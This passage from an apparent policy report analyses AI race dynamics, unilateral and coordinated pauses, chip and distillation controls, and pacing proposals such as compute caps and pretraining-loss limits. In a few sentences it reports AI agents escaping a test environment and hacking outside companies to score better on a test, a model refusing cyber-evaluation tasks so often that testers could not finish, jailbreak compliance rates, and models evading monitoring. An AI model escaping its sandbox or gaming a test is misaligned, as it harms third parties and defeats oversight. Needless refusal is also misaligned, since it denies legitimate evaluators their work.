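In that model's starting position, the follower is 4 points behind and gains 1 point a month, half from its own research (r = 0.5) and half from learning from the leader (d = 0.125). If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it has less left to learn, and it catches up after about 5.5 months (ln(1 + 0.125 × 4 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.125). After that it has only its own research, so the frontier moves at half its earlier speed.

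A follower that needs no help gains the full point a month. It catches up after four months and continues at the same speed.

| Closest follower | Gap, points | r | d | Months to reach the halted level | Points per month afterwards | Delay to the frontier after a year, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly depends on the leader | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Needs no help | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
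| Nearly level, with strong research of its own | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Nearly level, because it copies very fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

The last column assumes that the leader stays stopped for the whole year. Against the partly dependent follower, the delay is more than twice the lag and keeps growing. But any delay beyond the first 5.5 months comes after the follower has taken the lead, so it doesn't help a company that wants to stay in front.

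A follower can also catch up with a paused leader in less time than its original lag. If the partly dependent follower doubles the speed of its own research, perhaps with a model that the leader still sells, it catches up in 3.2 months and then moves at the frontier's old speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a similar result for two followers that start six months behind. One gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader and takes 12 months to catch up after the leader halts. The other, which has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, takes only 4.4 months because research in this model speeds up as AI improves. The 12 months is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the contrast between the two followers is more informative than either figure.

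A leader that wants to stay ahead does better to slow down than to stop. As long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could alone, the follower never overtakes it. In the starting position above, the leader could halve its speed indefinitely, and after two years the frontier would be a year behind where it would otherwise have been. But after one year at half speed, its lead would shrink from 4 points to 0.9, and if it then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven weeks.

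### Several companies at the front

The companies now at the frontier are in a worse position, because their closest rivals are nearly level. Google and OpenAI took the lead from each other repeatedly between November 2025 and March 2026. A company that takes the lead can evidently make progress without following someone else, so the third row of the table describes it best. If one of these companies stopped, the other would pass it in about two weeks and continue at 94 per cent of the earlier speed. In this case, Anthropic is right that a lone pause mainly changes who is in front.

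The fourth row shows that a pause can be useful even when a rival is close. The rival may be close because it copies very quickly, in which case it would slow to half speed soon after the leader stopped. But with several rivals at the front, a pause would work only if all of them were copiers, since a single independent one would determine how fast the frontier moved.

Rivals might also choose to slow down when one company does. Gan tests this with three equal laboratories, one of which adopts the very slow pace that would suit all three. The other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The first laboratory's restraint achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Even this partial benefit is uncertain, because rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and may not reinforce the restraint.

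A country can gain more than a company by slowing down alone. If the United States slowed all its developers, the closest remaining followers would be Chinese companies, whose models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. Those companies also seem to get some of their progress from American models, though how much is disputed. The first row of the table is therefore a better guide to an American slowdown than to one by Anthropic or OpenAI alone. A slowdown by China alone would barely delay progress at the frontier, but it would let American developers slow down more without being overtaken.

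### Spending a lead on safety

The case for spending a lead on safety is that a company can do months of safety work and still be first. This helps only if the company has something useful to do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to study, and that studying them would have been like using bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he had a coordinated slowdown in mind. A year or two is much longer than most measured lags, so a single company could get that much time only by slowing down gradually while its followers depended on it.

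A company can use its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that moves all its capability research to safety for 12 months. If what it learns stays useful, it should pause as soon as AI can automate machine learning engineering, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. If half the knowledge goes out of date and safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, the best time to start is about nine months later. Waiting until then lowers the probability by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting at once, so pausing early loses little, at least for a developer without rivals.

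*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival country to its model. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety while the rival keeps racing, the probability falls to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent from a joint pause of the same length. This result assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has finished. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival has finished too, the leader's caution can't remove that risk.

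In the same model, restraint can backfire. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the overall risk from 80 to 97 per cent. Making the leader's researchers use an older AI model lowers the leader's own risk to 68 per cent but raises the overall risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, so the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. These figures come from a scenario that assumes very high risk, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes.

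### Less careful developers

Anthropic's main reason for not promising to stop alone is that others would continue with weaker safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful companies that stopped would also lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. American companies and policymakers have the same worry about China.

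Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the assumption that a rival's progress is always a reason to race. In one of Grace's games, two players each own 10 units and can pay 1 unit to build a powerful AI. A player that builds alone takes everything the other has, but building by either player may destroy everything both own. If the probability of that is p, the expected payoffs are:

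- 9 − 20p for building alone, compared with 0 if neither builds
- −1 − 10p for building when the other does, compared with −10 for holding back

Below a 45 per cent risk, building is always better, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90 per cent, holding back is always better. Between those levels, each player does best to copy the other. Grace's example uses 50 per cent, where mutual restraint is stable if each player expects the other to hold back.

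Fast diffusion moves these boundaries because a lone builder soon has to share its advantage. If the builder could take only 4 units from the other player instead of 10, building would always be better when the risk was below 21 per cent, and holding back would always be better when it was above 75 per cent.

In the game, racing is still the better choice over a wide range of risks when the rival is already building. Grace replies with a different model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and half the benefit of a player's safety work also reaches its rival. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability, and unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. Grace finds that the other player should still put everything into safety, even though it would then have no chance of being first. Its safety work brings the winner halfway to full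 safety, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

Grace accepts that these models have many flaws. Their most questionable assumption is that a careless rival would use someone else's safety research. If it would, a company that gives up the lead still influences the developer that takes it. Otherwise, Anthropic's objection is much stronger, although a follower that depended on the leader would still take longer to reach dangerous capabilities.

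### Whether restraint spreads

One company's restraint could also matter because others copy it. A shared sense of danger, or fear of other people's disapproval, can hold back a technology without a treaty. Grace points out that countries have largely refrained from human cloning and from editing human embryos, even though both might bring a competitive advantage and no formal agreement requires restraint. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Early genetic engineering researchers also agreed to halt certain experiments until they had guidelines.

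AI is a harder case because its developers already earn a great deal from it and investors expect more. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI shares fell in September 2026 after several company heads called for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Grace thinks people overestimate such economic forces, and gives the example of penicillin, which nobody seriously tried to develop for a decade after Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. But the penicillin example shows that people can overlook a valuable technology, which is different from holding back one they are already selling.

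Events in 2026 give only partial support to the idea that one company's restraint leads others to follow. In April Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking skills. OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to give it only to a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it already had a programme for limited access and the same reasons for concern.

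Restraint in training has spread less. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and another company to score better on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI paused some model work again because it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical level of cyber capability. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

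Calls for restraint spread much faster. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his essay in September. But the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. That would let others check whether Anthropic was slowing down, but it didn't oblige the company to slow down.

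A company may also benefit from slowing down regardless of what its rivals do. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit working on AI safety, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that a few weeks later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was unwilling to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Departing staff take methods with them, so although a pause reduces a company's lead, it may protect part of that lead if it keeps researchers from leaving.

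### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic used to have a firmer commitment, which applied whatever competitors did. Earlier versions of its policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

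The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could replace all its researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
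- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise in effect commits Anthropic to use a lead for safety until the lead runs out. Anthropic will rarely be able to show that the promise applies, because its closest rivals are nearly level with it and it can't see their internal models. It also judges the size of its own lead. In other circumstances, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to. That permission has been explicit since April.

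### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November 2026 the debate had moved from when to release the strongest models to whether to release them at all. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics.

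This would make misuse harder but, as with Model 2, it would hold back followers and not the company that has the model. Keeping a model internal does not prevent accidents either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. That is a stronger form of restraint than withholding a finished model. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

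If nearly equal companies kept their models internal, the race would largely continue, since each could carry on with its own. Restraint would also be harder to copy, because a rival that sees no new releases can't tell whether a company has slowed down or is privately using a much better model.

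## Whether to slow the spread of research or to share it

Governments and companies partly control how fast AI research spreads. Governments can restrict the sale of chips, and companies can restrict who uses their models and how much they publish. They can also share their research, their models or the profits.

### The case for a longer lead

Slow diffusion gives a careful leader more time for safety work before anyone can pass it. It also simplifies agreements, because fewer developers would be able to work at the frontier, and a pause has to include all of them.

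Anthropic applies this reasoning to countries in its paper on 2028. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that new policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its preferred scenario, China can't match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic asks American policymakers to:

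- stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment
- punish large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help American companies share information about it
- promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to rely on Chinese systems

Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic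 frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

A 24-month American lead by the end of 2028 would require a sharp change in the two countries' relative pace. Suppose Chinese models were seven months behind, their average lag from 2023 to 2025, when Anthropic published its paper. For the lag to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, 31 months later, Chinese developers would have to cover only 26 months' worth of American progress in that time, or 84 per cent of the American pace. For the lag to reach 24 months, they would have to cover only 14 months' worth, or 45 per cent.

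The earlier catch-up model suggests why Anthropic wants to restrict both chips and distillation. Chip controls mainly reduce r, the pace of the follower's own research, while limits on distillation reduce d, the rate at which it learns from the leader. In this example, r starts at half the leader's pace and d at 1/14, which gives a lag of seven months.

| Policy | Eventual lag, months |
|---|---|
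| No new measures | 7 |
| The follower's own research slows to half its speed | 10.5 |
| The follower learns from the leader half as fast | 14 |
| Both | 21 |

The inputs are invented, and the lag would take years to level off. With both measures, it would be about 12 months after one year and 15 months after two years. Chip controls alone may achieve less than their supporters hope. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But MiniMax and Zhipu have stayed competitive while spending less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic.

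A national lead is also different from a company's lead. Even if every Chinese developer were two years behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be weeks apart and under the same pressure to hurry. The extra time would go to safety only if the American government slowed all of them or they agreed to slow down together.

### Controls on rented chips

American export controls long covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it said was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

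The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their own or their parent company's headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
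- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip capacity. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned users.

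One Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, they would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Without a licence, a data centre can therefore still rent enough chips to Chinese companies for small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model.

American policy has not moved consistently towards tighter control. The same rule scrapped most of an unenforced regulation from January 2025, including a planned control on exporting some models' parameters. In January 2026 the government had also relaxed its policy on selling certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. It now considers applications case by case under strict conditions instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Congress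 may tighten the controls again. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed stronger restrictions on chip sales to China, which committee members want in the annual defence bill.

The clearest early report of the remote-access rule's effects concerns Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the company, who said that it usually releases a major model every six months and expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new model came out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, a one-year interval would raise Moonshot's average lag from five months to eight. The lag would grow further if a shortage of chips also made each model weaker.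 But this is an anonymous account of what the company expects in the worst case, published a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot may keep some of its access if data centres obtain licences.

### Controls on distillation

Chip controls are less effective if a follower can save computing power by training on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. But distillation also requires chips, and Anthropic argues that a severe enough shortage would hinder it too.

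Distillation is harder to regulate because it has many legitimate uses. Even the advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI calls it a "legitimate and useful technique", but objects to its industrial-scale use to extract restricted capabilities, often through intermediaries that hide where the requests come from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had neither put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy against it.

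So far, companies have done most of the blocking. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of their conversations with Claude, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures may be working. The Business Times reports that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Lambert considers distillation almost impossible to prevent, but a company doesn't have to prevent it completely to lengthen its lead.

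### The case for sharing

If everyone soon gets the gains from AI research, being first matters less. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent if every laboratory publishes its research instantly. Real sharing would be slower and less complete, so it would remove only part of the incentive to race.

Sharing could also prevent one company or government from gaining too much power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either. He wants people facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, to have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips, chipmaking equipment and AI's economic benefits, and deny the hardware to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards.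 He does not, however, conclude that companies should publish their research.

A leader can share the benefits of AI without sharing its methods, for example by helping poorer countries get new medicines developed with AI. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is safer than spreading the research. In the earlier example, halving both the lead and the enmity left the risk of disaster at 60 per cent. If the leader shared only the benefits, it would keep its full lead, and halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20 per cent.

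This works only if the followers believe the leader will keep its promise after winning. Members of Amodei's coalition would have some reason to believe it, because they would share chips and benefits from the start. China would have much less reason to expect a share. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to a medieval army of swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and a government that takes the comparison seriously will try very hard not to be the one behind.

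### Open-weight models and defence

Advocates of open-weight models argue that they help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders may also need a model that doesn't refuse to handle attack code. When the safety non-profit SaferAI tested models on cyberattacks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish.

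GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber operations or dual-use biology. Zhipu can add safeguards to the version it runs on its own servers, but people who download the parameters can remove any safeguards from their copies, and Zhipu cannot recall those copies. The non-profit FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix their models.

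Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

When a model's dangers are uncertain, its developer has good reason to wait before releasing it, because a model can be released later but can't be recalled. The benefit of waiting depends on what other developers do. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months, withholding this one gives defenders at most five extra months.

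### Secrecy and outside checks

Secrecy protects a lead but also hides what outsiders need to check a company's claims. Amodei proposes both secrecy and outside checks. He wants companies to guard their models' parameters closely, and he wants a law requiring them to submit powerful models to independent testing.

Within one country, a company can keep its research secret and still be checked by showing evaluators confidential material and letting them publish their conclusions. The public must then trust the evaluators' judgement, as it had to when METR could not publish much of its evidence about Anthropic. This is much harder between rival countries, because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of looking for secrets. A country that hides its research to stay ahead will therefore find it harder to prove that it is keeping to an agreement. But some information is less sensitive,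 such as the number of chips a company is running, which reveals little about its training methods.

### Whether controls create independent rivals

Controls could also backfire by pushing followers to develop their own chips and methods. Anthropic sees little evidence of this for chips. China began its major investments in chipmaking years before the export controls, and Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to one analysis that Anthropic cites. But that share would halve if Nvidia's output doubled while Huawei's held steady, so it is weak evidence of how fast China is progressing.

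Methods are easier to improve under pressure. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match ones with two to three trillion parameters. Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers are innovating but argues that this doesn't make up for their shortage of chips.

Controls such as restrictions on distillation could make a later pause less effective, even if followers stay just as far behind, because followers may respond by building up their own research. In the catch-up model's starting position, the follower is four months behind, and a leader that stops for a year delays the frontier by 8.8 months. A more independent follower, with r at 0.75 and d at 0.0625, is also four months behind. But if the leader stops, this follower catches up in 4.6 months and then moves at three-quarters of the frontier's old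 speed, so the delay after a year is only 6.5 months.

### Spreading safety methods without dangerous capabilities

Almost everyone in this debate wants safety methods to spread quickly and dangerous capabilities to spread slowly or not at all. Two open-weight tools that The Next Web describes show how far the two can be separated. The French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. In the same week, the American company Cisco released Antares, a set of models that search computer code for vulnerabilities.

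Shieldstral is fairly safe to share. An attacker could use a copy to practise getting requests past the filter, and a government could give it rules for censorship, but it doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Antares is riskier because it finds vulnerabilities, and no version of it could find them only for a program's owner. An attacker can use the same information and needs only one unprotected copy of the program, while the owner has to write a fix and get it installed everywhere.

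An AI developer can still give defenders a head start. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits too. Five months is a long time to patch a browser that updates itself, but it may be too little for a hospital to secure old equipment. Faster spread would shorten the head start for both.

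The same difficulty arises in automated AI research. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. A reliable way to check that code automatically would improve safety, since it could catch errors and sabotage that people miss. It would also remove the bottleneck, so a company that published it would help its rivals both supervise their AI agents better and automate their research faster.

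## Coordinated pauses and limits on the pace of progress

A company that pauses development alone mostly gives its lead to its closest rival, but companies that pause or slow down together can keep their positions. Several proposals since 2023 would coordinate this, and they differ in who has to act, what they limit and how anyone would check compliance. How quickly self-improvement gains spread affects all three.

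### Two proposals for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

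MIRI's draft treaty is far more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its members would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue safely, but people could go on using today's safe applications. Members would:

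- ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22
- keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, where inspectors can monitor it
- ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify

The training limit is 10^24 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26, which is a hundred times the limit. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24, so the rule on clusters makes the training limit much harder to evade. The limits are this strict because MIRI believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). Abecassis compares the agreement to the defensive military alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

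### From pausing to pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, calls for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but does not call for a pause or specify a limit. Its signatories disagree about how to use such tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, another signatory, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

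Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains why pacing appeals to people who dislike a pause. A country that halts AI development may have to resume later from a worse position, whereas pacing lets it speed up or slow down as its security and institutions allow. But he thinks no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Amodei offered one answer in September 2026, in three steps:

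1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.
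3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in that order. On 30 November Amodei also proposed a more specific rule, a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

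Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and uses each one to build the next. If it could not start work on the next model until a waiting period ended, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Under this rule, if the company sells the new model during the wait, a foreign follower could use it for AI research up to 90 days before the company itself could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that cover only internal use from uniform waits that also cover customers. A uniform wait would remove the follower's advantage but delay revenue.

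### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. On 22 November he followed this with a proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

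loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A loss of 0.90 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.90), and a loss of 0.70 reduces that number to about two.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well by then. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a first common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

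OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, rather than 11 months. Setting a slightly stricter limit would therefore gain developers little time, and a few months of negotiation could use up the whole window. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data.

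Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's −ln probabilities add up to 210. A model that splits the passage into 210 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while one that splits it into 300 has a loss of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters and giving every model the same text easily fixes this.

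### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data but objected to loss as the basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable.

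Second, a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training in a way that raises the measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who can read the company's training code and data.

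According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects companies to use the time to find better training methods.

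Fast diffusion strengthens the first objection. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months because reinforcement learning was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. A limit only on pretraining would still allow reinforcement learning, the method that has let followers catch up fastest.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and his co-authors accept most of the criticism but still favour Pachocki's proposal. They think companies could amend a flawed standard later, and that having one would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of progress. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent runaway self-improvement.

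### Limits on research

A limit on finished models lets companies keep looking for better methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress a company has made but not used. If methods improve sixfold during a one-year limit, the first training run afterwards gets the sixfold gain at once.

If a pause limits models but not research, there is also a risk that developers outside the agreement will obtain the unused methods through theft or leaks. The members would then be doing research for those developers. The case for limiting research as well as models is therefore stronger the faster ideas spread.

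The AI Futures Project has published several proposals for slowing AI progress. In one, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they would use that time to set up a more durable arrangement.

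In their example, a company without a cap spends roughly 65 per cent of its computing power on capability research. Reducing that to 15 per cent would divide its research compute by 4.3. By Greenblatt's formula, research would continue at about half its earlier speed if research labour stayed the same, and at under a quarter if labour fell by the same factor, as it might when AI agents do most of the work. But the cap does not limit the company's total computing power. If that grew fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months.

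*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of options from AI Futures Project, includes a rule that deliberately uses diffusion. Companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from the safety work. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would fund the work itself and then share the benefit with all its competitors, so inspectors would not have to decide which experiments really concerned safety.

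The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That delay is longer than any of the measured lags between leaders and followers, so different developers might be at the frontier by the time the limits applied.

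| Proposal | Who must act | What it limits | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Training models stronger than GPT-4, for at least six months | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | States, led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Tracking chips and inspecting their use |
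| *Pacing the Frontier* | The American government, with others | Nothing yet | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei | Companies first, then democracies, then other states | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside companies |
| Pachocki | Frontier developers | Pretraining loss and other measures | No adjudicator named |
| Larsen and Dean | Frontier companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Audited records of chip use |
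| SAFE AI Act | The American government | Growth in capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

### How many developers have to join

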